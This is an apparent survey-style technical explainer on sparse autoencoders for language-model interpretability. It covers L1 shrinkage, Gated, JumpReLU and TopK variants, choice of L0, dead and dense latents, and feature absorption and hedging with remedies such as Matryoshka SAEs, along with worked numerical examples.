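The derivative is $-2(s-a)+\lambda$, so the minimum is at $a = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a true strength of 1 is estimated as 0.9. The penalty causes this bias, and better inference can't remove it, because the loss is lowest at exactly 0.9 and a solver that runs to convergence will return that value.

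The sparsity penalty reduces every active latent by the same amount, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. If the reduction is 0.1, a strength of 0.2 is halved, and any strength below 0.1 becomes zero.

### Shrinkage in a trained SAE

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured this effect in Pythia-70M. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of the six layers. On average, the reconstructions were between 84% and 89% as long as the original activations in the first five layers and 99.5% as long in the last.

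This ratio overstates shrinkage because leaving features out also makes a reconstruction shorter. If an SAE's squared error is 19% of the activations' squared length, its reconstructions will be about 10% too short even when rescaling them wouldn't reduce the error. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses a better measure, the number $\gamma$ that gives the lowest error when every reconstruction is divided by it. A value below 1 indicates shrinkage.

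Wright and Sharkey also tried to repair their SAEs. They froze the encoder, so that the same latents stayed active, and trained a scaling factor for each latent without the L1 penalty. Replacing the language model's activations with SAE reconstructions raises its perplexity. Rescaling the latents reversed only 16% of that increase, and retraining the decoder as well reversed 24%.

### Gated SAEs

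A Gated SAE confines the L1 penalty to the choice of active latents by computing two numbers for each latent. The first is a gate value $g$, and the latent is active only if $g$ is positive. The second is the strength the latent reports when it is active. Both use the same direction in the encoder, with different scales and offsets. The loss is

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(g)\|_1 + \|x-\hat x_g\|_2^2,$$

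where $\hat x_g$ is a reconstruction from the positive gate values instead of the reported strengths. The gate needs this third term because an on/off switch has no useful gradient. The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, which prevents the shrunken gate values from affecting the dictionary.

In the one-direction example, the gate learns $s - 0.1$ and the other path learns $s$. The SAE now recovers a strength of 1 correctly, but the gate still drops features weaker than 0.1. A Gated SAE therefore removes shrinkage from active latents, but the L1 penalty still determines which latents are active.

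Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was close to 1 for Gated SAEs, but fell further below 1 for ordinary SAEs as the penalty increased. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents for similar fidelity, even though the ordinary SAEs had 50% more latents to offset their lower training compute.

Correcting the strengths in a frozen ordinary SAE produced only a small part of this improvement. The rest came from better encoder and decoder directions, which suggests that the L1 penalty also harms the dictionary. Human ratings did not establish that Gated latents were easier to interpret.

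### JumpReLU and its approximate gradient

JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if its weighted sum is below a threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves the value unchanged. A Gated SAE with shared directions computes the same function, with a threshold of 0.1 in the example above. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train the thresholds with a penalty on the number of active latents:

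$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_0.$$

For a single direction with feature strength $s$, switching the latent on adds $\lambda$ to the loss, and leaving it off adds $s^2$. The best code therefore keeps the feature at full strength if $s$ is above $\sqrt\lambda$ (about 0.45 when $\lambda = 0.2$) and drops it otherwise. This removes shrinkage, but weak features still disappear.

The threshold is hard to train because a tiny change in $\theta$ usually leaves the loss on a given activation unchanged. Occasionally it switches a latent on or off and the loss jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. The average loss over all activations does change smoothly, and its gradient is

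$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i=\theta_i]-\lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's weighted sum, $p_i$ is the probability density of that sum, and $I_i$ is the increase in reconstruction error from switching the latent off at the threshold. If a borderline latent reduces the error by less than $\lambda$, training raises its threshold.

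Almost no activation lands exactly on the threshold, so training estimates the threshold's gradient from activations within a small window around it. This is a form of straight-through estimation, which substitutes an approximate gradient where the true one is zero. A wider window includes more activations, which makes the estimates less noisy but biases them, because some of those activations aren't really borderline. Thresholds should be hardest to set correctly for rare latents, since they supply the fewest examples.

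At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs preserved Gemma 2 9B's predictions at least as well as TopK SAEs and better than Gated SAEs. They also had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did.

### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE needs no sparsity penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted it because it avoids L1 shrinkage and lets researchers choose L0 directly. But it gives every activation the same number of latents. If $k$ is 32 and an activation contains three features, the other 29 latents can only split those features or fit noise. If the activation contains 80 features, at least 48 have no latent of their own.

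Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax the limit of $k$ latents per activation by sharing it across a batch. For a batch of $n$ activations, training keeps the $nk$ largest latent values, however they are distributed among the activations. One of their SAEs used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others.

BatchTopK has a different problem, because whether a latent is active during training depends on the other activations in the batch. After training, a single fixed threshold for all latents replaces the batch rule, and naturally weak features are more likely to fall below it. JumpReLU avoids this by learning a separate threshold for each latent.

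BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, it also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU for all three values of $k$ (16, 32 and 64), but it preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at $k=16$.

### Too few or too many active latents

Each of these methods requires choosing L0, either directly or through $\lambda$. Setting L0 too low changes the dictionary as well as the codes. Suppose two perpendicular features always have strength 1 when present, and each code can use only one latent. Half of the activations that contain feature 2 also contain feature 1. With the correct dictionary, the code for an activation that contains both features always misses one of them.

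Tilting direction 2 towards feature 1 by an angle $\varphi$ lowers the squared error by $\sin 2\varphi$ when both features are present, and raises it by $\sin^2\varphi$ when feature 2 is alone. For small angles, the decrease is proportional to $\varphi$ and the increase to $\varphi^2$, so some tilt always lowers the average error. The best angle is about 32 degrees, which lowers the average error on activations with feature 2 from 0.5 to 0.19. The codes here are the best ones possible with a single latent, so the encoder doesn't cause the tilt.

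*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) proves that when an SAE's L0 is below the number of features present, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error. The paper demonstrates this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Two features were present on average, and feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the correct directions. Another SAE was started at the correct solution and trained with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0, but no component of each other's features.

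When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the latents acquired a negative component of feature 0. A likely reason is that the SAE's constant offset covers the average amount of feature 0 that the codes leave out. When a feature makes feature 0 less likely, its latent has to subtract some of that offset. In a language model, this could give a latent for French poetry a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

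They repeated the experiment with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, while the correct dictionary's was 4.88. The low limit affected every latent. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a higher limit did much more damage. TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 artificial features at $k=20$ but only 23.4% at $k=50$.

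The direction in which L0 changed during training also mattered. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents remained wrong.

These results complicate comparisons between SAE types, because researchers usually rank them by reconstruction error at a fixed L0. If that L0 is too low, the ranking can favor the type that mixes features most effectively.

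The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions, expecting mixed latents to overlap more. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that could use only a few latents also performed best near 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

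The evidence for a specific L0 is weaker. For one Gemma layer, the similarity barely changed across a wide range of L0, and the authors recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The argument also assumes that the true directions are nearly perpendicular. If a network gives related features similar directions, a correct dictionary will contain overlapping directions too. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed.

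### Latents that stop firing

Researchers call a latent dead if it never activates. A dead latent receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it can remain useless for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it hadn't activated in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% were dead when they took no precautions. Dead latents waste computation and leave fewer directions to represent the network's features.

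Resampling periodically gives dead latents new weights. For example, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) uses 1,024 latents, resamples dead ones every 10 epochs, and replaces at most 2% at a time.

Gao and colleagues instead start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add an auxiliary loss. The dead latents with the largest weighted sums produce a reconstruction $\hat e$ of the error $e = x-\hat x$ left by the active latents, and the training loss includes a small multiple of $\|e-\hat e\|_2^2$. These dead latents then receive a gradient and can become active again. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) still uses a version of this loss, and *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) extends it to latents that fire too rarely but aren't yet dead.

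A revived latent doesn't necessarily represent a missing feature. The reconstruction error also includes the active latents' mistakes, such as the remainder left by a misaligned direction, and the auxiliary loss rewards fitting those too. The loss also doesn't always prevent dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, the number of dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs rose at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss. Those latents still fired occasionally, which suggests that training had reached a poor local minimum.

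### Latents that fire too often

The opposite problem is dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens tended to be harder to interpret. These made up less than 0.06% of the latents in an SAE with about 131,000. The researchers suggested changing the loss to discourage such latents, but warned that this might make reconstruction worse.

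Sun and Stolfo (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense latents reflect something real in the activations. They found that removing the subspace these latents occupied suppressed dense latents in new SAEs trained on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared. Sun and Stolfo also identified possible functions for several groups of dense latents, including tracking a token's position and regulating how uncertain the model's output is.

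Dense latents often came in pairs with opposite directions. Since an SAE's latents can't be negative, it would need such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is positive half the time, each latent fires on about half of all tokens. The activations do contain this quantity, but it doesn't fit the assumption that features are usually absent.

The retraining experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on the data, but it doesn't show that each one is a separate feature. One of Sun and Stolfo's groups of dense latents reconstructs principal components. Training choices can also create dense latents. Gao and colleagues found that when L0 approached the number of dimensions, latents became dense and the SAEs recovered known features less well. Firing frequency alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a latent is an artefact.

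### When reconstruction alone recovers the features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies what an SAE learns without an L1 penalty. In its model, features are independent, each is absent with probability $S$, and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder. As $S$ approaches 1, almost every non-zero activation contains a single feature. The true dictionary then gives exact codes, because the projections onto the other directions are zero or negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as features, this solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents.

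These conditions are very restrictive. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for at most $2n$ directions whose pairwise inner products are all zero or negative, so the result covers at most 1,024 features in a 512-dimensional residual stream. Cui and colleagues simulated 200 features in 20 dimensions, which exceeds the limit of 40. The latents still responded to fewer features each as the data became sparser, so the trend may hold even where the proof doesn't apply.

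Cui and colleagues describe two failures that occur when several features are present. The first is a kind of shrinkage that doesn't come from a penalty. If features 2 and 3 have opposite directions and strengths of 1 and 0.8, they mostly cancel, and the SAE assigns them strengths of 0.2 and 0. No encoder could do better from this activation alone, because it contains only the difference of 0.2.

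In the second failure, the SAE misses active features. With three feature directions at 120 degrees and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is avoidable, because the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation as the true strengths, so an L1 solver with a small penalty would also find feature 2.

In this example, an SAE with four latents can reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly using the two coordinate axes and their opposites, while the three true directions leave an error. Without a limit on the number of active latents, training would therefore lead to the axes rather than the true features. This contradicts another claim by Cui and colleagues, that the true directions minimise the reconstruction error here even if the SAE has more latents than features.

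Their proposed remedy starts from the difference between reconstructing an activation and recovering its code. If $r$ is the error in the code, the reconstruction error is $\|Dr\|_2^2$, which can be small even when $r$ is large. Their weighted SAE minimises

$$\sum_i \gamma_i^2 (x_i-\hat x_i)^2,$$

and gives less weight to entries of the activation that mix more features. Since nobody knows how mixed each entry is, they use variance as a guide and give more weight where it is higher.

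In simulations with relatively dense features, the weighted SAE recovered the true codes more accurately. On Pythia-160M, it raised the average automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points, with gains between 0.8 and 6.9 points across the 12 layers. A weaker version of the weighting lowered the score slightly in two layers. Higher scores don't establish that the SAE recovers the network's features better. The weighting can't restore features that cancel. In the example with opposite directions, the reconstruction is already perfect, so the weighted error is zero for any weights.

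## Features that are nested, correlated or not single directions

Sparse coding's usual prior treats features as independent, but many aren't. For example, text about jazz is always about music. When features are nested or correlated, an SAE can lower its loss by learning directions that differ from the network's features.

SAEs can misrepresent nested or correlated features in three main ways. In splitting, an SAE has separate latents for jazz, rock and opera but none for music in general. In absorption, it has a music latent, but a jazz latent activates in its place on jazz. In hedging, the SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, so one latent learns a blend of them.

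### One example, three errors

Suppose a network represents music and jazz along orthogonal unit directions $m$ and $j$, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Music occurs without jazz on 20% of tokens, where the activation is $m$, and with jazz on 10%, where it is $m+j$. The activation is zero on the rest.

| Outcome | Directions learned | Active on other music | Active on jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
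| Correct | $m$ and $j$ | music latent | both latents |
| Absorption | $m$ and $(m+j)/\sqrt2$ | music latent | jazz latent only |
| Hedging | $0.92m+0.38j$ | the only latent, at 0.92 | the only latent, at 1.31 |

Splitting requires more genres. If the other 20% of tokens were half rock and half opera, each with its own direction, an SAE with three latents could learn one blend per genre. All three would contain $m$, but none would represent music in general.

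Splitting can be harmless. If an SAE has one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, a researcher can still find both. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent looks correct on most examples, and researchers wouldn't think to check the exceptions.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a related error called composition, which doesn't require nesting. If colours and shapes vary independently, an SAE with enough latents can learn "red triangle" as a single latent, so that a red triangle needs one active latent instead of two.

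### Why the objective rewards absorption

With separate latents for music and jazz, exactly one latent is active on 20% of tokens and both are active on 10%. The average L0 is $0.2 + 2\times0.1 = 0.40$. Each active latent has a value of 1, so the average L1 is also 0.40.

Replacing the jazz direction with $(m+j)/\sqrt2$ lets this latent reconstruct the jazz tokens exactly with a value of $\sqrt2$, while the music latent stays at zero. The average L0 falls to 0.30 and the average L1 to $0.2 + 0.1\sqrt2 = 0.341$. Since both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, any penalty on L0 or L1 favours the one with absorption. No dictionary with unit-length directions can have a lower average L1 without adding reconstruction error, because the L1 norm of an exact code is never smaller than the length of the activation.

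Even a perfect solver would lead to absorption, although an encoder might make it worse. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a factor of ½ on the squared error, the best possible codes give an average objective of 0.033 for the absorbing dictionary, which is lower than the 0.038 for the correct one.

Training a TopK SAE also rewards absorption. If $k$ is 1, the correct dictionary misses a feature on every jazz token, while the absorbing dictionary makes no error. With a larger $k$, absorption frees a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere.

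*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and proved a more general version of the result. In the proof, the jazz latent's direction is $j + \delta m$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the average L1 in our example is $0.2 + 0.1(2-\delta)$. At full absorption this is 0.30 instead of 0.341 because the proof lets the direction grow longer. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison with unit-length directions and also finds that L1 falls as absorption increases.

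Absorption is often only partial. A merged latent fixes the ratio between the two features, so it can't reconstruct them exactly if their strengths vary separately. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four artificial features, one of which occurred only with another, and varied the strength of the general feature. The general latent fired at 0.22 when both features were at strength 1, but didn't fire when the general feature fell to 0.75. They also saw weak absorption when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require perfect nesting.

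### What a prior that knew the dependence would do

The prior behind the L1 penalty favors absorption because, under it, latents are independent. We can see this most easily by considering only whether each latent is on or off, and scoring a code by its negative log probability.

If the prior has the correct frequency for each latent but assumes independence, the average negative log prior is 0.94 nats per token for the separate latents and 0.83 for the absorbing dictionary. The value is higher for separate latents because the prior assigns too low a probability to music and jazz occurring together. Music is always present when jazz is, so activating the music latent as well as the jazz latent should add nothing to the negative log prior.

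With a prior that has the correct joint probabilities, both dictionaries take 0.80 nats, so the prior favours neither absorption nor the separate latents. Varying strengths can break the tie. If the strengths of music and jazz vary independently, they are also independent in the correct code. In the absorbing code, the music latent has to make up the difference between the two strengths, so its value depends on the jazz latent's value. A prior that models which latents occur together but treats their strengths as independent would then favour the correct dictionary.

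Chanin and colleagues suggest hierarchical sparse coding as a possible direction. This method uses penalties that link general and specific latents, and it requires the researcher or the algorithm to identify which features are nested.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption while testing whether SAE latents could identify the first letter of a word. The answer is unambiguous for every token, and the model Gemma-2-2B does the task well. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by solved examples, and recorded the activation of the word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

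Most letters had one or two latents that clearly matched them, but no SAE identified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be right when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to miss fewer words but were wrong more often.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly. Instead, a latent specific to the word "short" in its various forms fired. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

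To check whether the model used this component, they removed the "short" latent and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. It fell far more than when they removed any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, so the model was using the latent's information about the letter, not only its information about the word.

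They turned this case into a metric, the absorption rate:

1. Find the latents that represent a letter. Train a probe on the best single latent, then add latents one at a time for as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This avoids counting ordinary splitting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
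3. For each word, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter relative to the average of the other letters.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

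Chanin and colleagues applied this to SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. It varied greatly by letter but showed no clear trend across layers. They found some absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK and ordinary L1 SAEs trained on other models.

The direction of these results fits the calculation, since a wider SAE has more latents to spare for specific words and a lower L0 makes each saved latent more valuable. The absolute rates are less certain. The metric does not count cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly, so it probably underestimates absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has copied the letter to another token by then, so removing latents from the original word has little effect.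 Spelling is also unusually favourable to absorption, since a given word always starts with the same letter.

### When there are too few latents

A narrower SAE leaves fewer latents for absorption but makes hedging more likely. In the music example, suppose the SAE has only one latent and no constant offset. If its direction is $m$, it misses jazz completely, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the direction towards $j$ reduces the error on jazz tokens and increases it on other music tokens. The average error is lowest, at 0.059, when the direction is 22.5 degrees from $m$. This is the direction in the last row of the first table.

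*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this effect and distinguished it from absorption. The reconstruction error causes hedging, while the sparsity penalty causes absorption. Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, and the features must be correlated but need not be nested. Hedging also changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas in absorption the encoder of the music latent subtracts jazz so that the latent stays inactive, but its decoder direction remains correct. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) showed that a low limit on active latents also mixes features, even when the dictionary has enough latents.

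They tested an SAE with one latent on two artificial features. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of the first feature's occurrences, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. The calculation for the music example gives 0.24 at these frequencies. When the features were positively correlated but not nested, a strong L1 penalty prevented hedging, because a latent that blended the two features would have fired more often. When they were negatively correlated, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly when they were correlated but not nested.

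When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's constant offset still gained a component of the missing feature, equal to that feature's average strength.

To measure hedging in a language model, the study relies on what happens when an SAE gets more latents. If an old latent contains part of a feature that now has its own latent, that part should disappear from the old one. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, then made two versions of each, one of which had 64 extra latents. They trained both versions on another 250 million tokens and compared the original latents' decoder directions. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference for latent $i$, the hedging degree is

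$$h = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\Delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{random}}\Delta_i\|\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of original latents, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new directions, and $P_{\text{random}}$ projects onto the space spanned by 64 random ones.

Among SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was much higher in those with 4,096 or fewer. It fell as the SAEs grew but never reached zero. It was higher for BatchTopK SAEs than for L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages blends of positively correlated features.

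A single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to respond to stylesheet links in web pages. The original latent whose component along the new latent's direction shrank the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used for such links. This is the kind of change expected from hedging.

The decline with width is good evidence for hedging in narrow SAEs. The small positive values in wide SAEs are weaker evidence, because the baseline from random directions may be too low. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both new latents and ordinary training changes are likely to lie mostly along those directions. Even without hedging, they could therefore overlap more than random directions do.

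### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep general latents intact by training dictionaries of several sizes inside one another. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has one ordered list of latents. The first $m_1$ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from any sparsity penalty and auxiliary loss, the loss is

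$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\|x-\hat x_m\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal M$ is the set of sizes.

Suppose the inner dictionary has only the music latent and the full one also has the jazz latent. If the music latent does not fire on jazz tokens, the inner dictionary reconstructs none of the activation on them, and its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.10 if the latent does fire. This extra error outweighs the sparsity gained from absorption unless the sparsity penalty is large.

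In an artificial data set with features arranged in a tree, a Matryoshka SAE recovered general features that a standard SAE absorbed. Bussmann and colleagues also trained standard SAEs of different sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names, including "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because that name had its own latent.

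The nested loss makes hedging worse, however, because the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs. In the music example, with no sparsity penalty and equal weight on both levels, the correct dictionary has a total error of 0.10. Tilting the music direction about 13 degrees towards jazz reduces the total to 0.076, because it lowers the error of the inner reconstruction more than it raises the error of the full one.

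The hedging study therefore gives each level an adjustable weight. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts it, so the two errors can partly cancel. With one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave almost correct latents. On Gemma-2-2B, results on several tests were best when each level had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level. Results on one test of removing misleading correlations were better with larger weights, which the researchers couldn't explain. A single weight also can't balance every pair of features, because the two errors depend on how often the features occur together.

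### Two regularisation methods from 2026

Jin and colleagues add a penalty to an existing SAE instead of changing its structure. For each latent, C²R finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction and adds

$$\rho^2\big(\|z_1\|_2+\|z_2\|_2\big),$$

averaged over all latents. Here $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, with negative values set to zero, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ list the two latents' values across a batch. Unlike L1, these norms depend on how a latent's values are spread over many activations.

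In the music example, the sum of the two norms is lower for the correct dictionary (proportional to 0.86) than for full absorption (0.89), but it is lower still (0.83) when the jazz latent takes over about 41% of the music feature. Minimising the norms alone would therefore lead to partial absorption. The factor $\rho^2$ prevents this in the example because it is zero when the directions are orthogonal. Jin and colleagues derive the general condition under which the norms discourage further absorption and report that it held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in a trained SAE.

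They compared C²R with Matryoshka SAEs and with OrtSAE, which directly penalises similar decoder directions. All the SAEs used BatchTopK and had 65,536 latents, with 100 active on average, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives averages over five training runs. Fidelity measures how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect. Similarity is the average cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour, a rough sign of composition.

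| Method | Fidelity | Absorption rate | Similarity | Latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.191 | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.036 | 0.187 | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.082 | 0.104 | 1.06 |
| C²R | 0.963 | 0.066 | 0.099 | 1.04 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption but slightly worse fidelity. C²R removed about two-thirds of the absorption without losing fidelity, but it beat OrtSAE on absorption by less than the uncertainty between runs. On Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka SAEs again had slightly less absorption than C²R (0.035 versus 0.041). On Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK's absorption rate was already below 0.01. Matryoshka SAEs also did best on two tests that edited latents to change what a classifier could detect.

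C²R and OrtSAE both discourage latents with similar directions, so if the network represented music and jazz in similar directions, these methods would push the correct latents apart. A low similarity score is also weak evidence of accuracy when training penalises similarity.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training text instead of the loss. They replace each token with "..." with probability 0.3 before the language model reads it, and train the SAE on the resulting activations. The missing words change the context of the remaining ones, which is meant to separate features that usually occur together.

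They tested this on Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the absorption score (higher means less absorption) from 86.1 to 88.5 for Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 for Gemma-2-2B. At L0 values of 80 and 160, masking slightly lowered the score on Gemma. On Pythia, masking reduced explained variance at an L0 of 20 from 72.2% to 71.3%. With masking, probes trained on the latents did better on unfamiliar data, but still worse than probes trained directly on activations.

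Masking can weaken associations that come from context, such as the one between a topic and its usual vocabulary, but not logical connections. The word "short" starts with S even when its neighbours are missing, which may limit how much masking can reduce the kind of absorption that the first-letter test measures.

### Features that form a circle

Some features don't correspond to a single direction, even when they aren't correlated with anything else. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models arrange the days of the week around one circle and the months of the year around another. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if it can't be separated into independent lower-dimensional parts. A circle's two coordinates aren't independent, because knowing one restricts the other to at most two values.

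Researchers found circular features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and examining the shape of the activations each group reconstructed. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and editing the position on the circle affected their answers.

An SAE can represent the seven days of the week, arranged in a circle of radius 1, in at least two ways. It can use four latents, for the positive and negative directions of two axes. Each day then needs up to two active latents, and the average L1 is 1.27. It can also use seven latents, one pointing at each day. Each day then needs only one active latent and has an L1 of 1, so the sparsity penalty is lower.

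The seven latents reconstruct every day exactly, and each has a simple explanation, such as "Tuesday". But the code for a day doesn't contain which day comes next. That information is only in the angles between decoder directions, and the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A researcher who examines the latents one at a time would miss this structure, which the model uses for arithmetic.

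If the position on the circle varies continuously, a finite set of latents can't reconstruct every position exactly with one active at a time. Twelve evenly spaced latents leave 2.3% of the squared length unexplained, and 24 leave 0.6%. Wider SAEs can therefore keep splitting the circle into smaller pieces, even though the network has only one two-dimensional feature.

### The shapes an encoder can detect

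The encoder also limits the kinds of features an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) describes how each type of encoder assumes something about the geometry of features. A ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits features that such a boundary can separate from everything else.

Suppose three concepts lie on the same line, at distances 0, 1 and 3 from the origin. A ReLU latent can isolate the first or the last, but if it is active at 1, it must also be active at 0 or 3. A TopK encoder without separate thresholds compares only the projections onto its directions. Tripling an activation's length doesn't change which latents it selects, so it can distinguish concepts by angle but not by distance. It also activates a fixed number of latents, which is a poor fit if one concept needs two dimensions and another needs ten.

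Hindupur and colleagues propose an encoder that instead measures how far an activation is from a set of learned points. This lets a latent respond to a limited region, such as the middle concept on the line, and lets the number of active latents vary. The design assumes that nearby activations belong to the same concept, but in superposition an unrelated feature can move an activation a long way without changing whether the concept is present. Two types of SAE may therefore find different features in the same activations even if both are trained properly.

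### Independence between neighbouring activations

The standard objective also treats the codes of different activations as independent. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this damages features in vision models, which divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. An object usually covers several neighbouring patches, but the SAE loss is a sum of terms computed separately for each patch. Shuffling the patches' positions leaves the loss unchanged, so the objective does not favour a feature that covers a whole object over one with holes in it.

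This independence assumption differs from the one behind absorption, which concerns latents within a single code. The researchers showed that neighbouring patches are related by predicting each patch's DINOv2 activations from those of the patches around it. Neighbours explained more than the same number of random patches from the same image, so the relationship isn't due only to the image's overall content.

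Spatial-SAE divides each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. The loss is lower when neighbouring patches have similar smooth parts and different local parts. The encoder predicts the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, then encodes what remains of the patch's own activation. Training such an encoder approximates MAP inference under a prior that links neighbouring codes.

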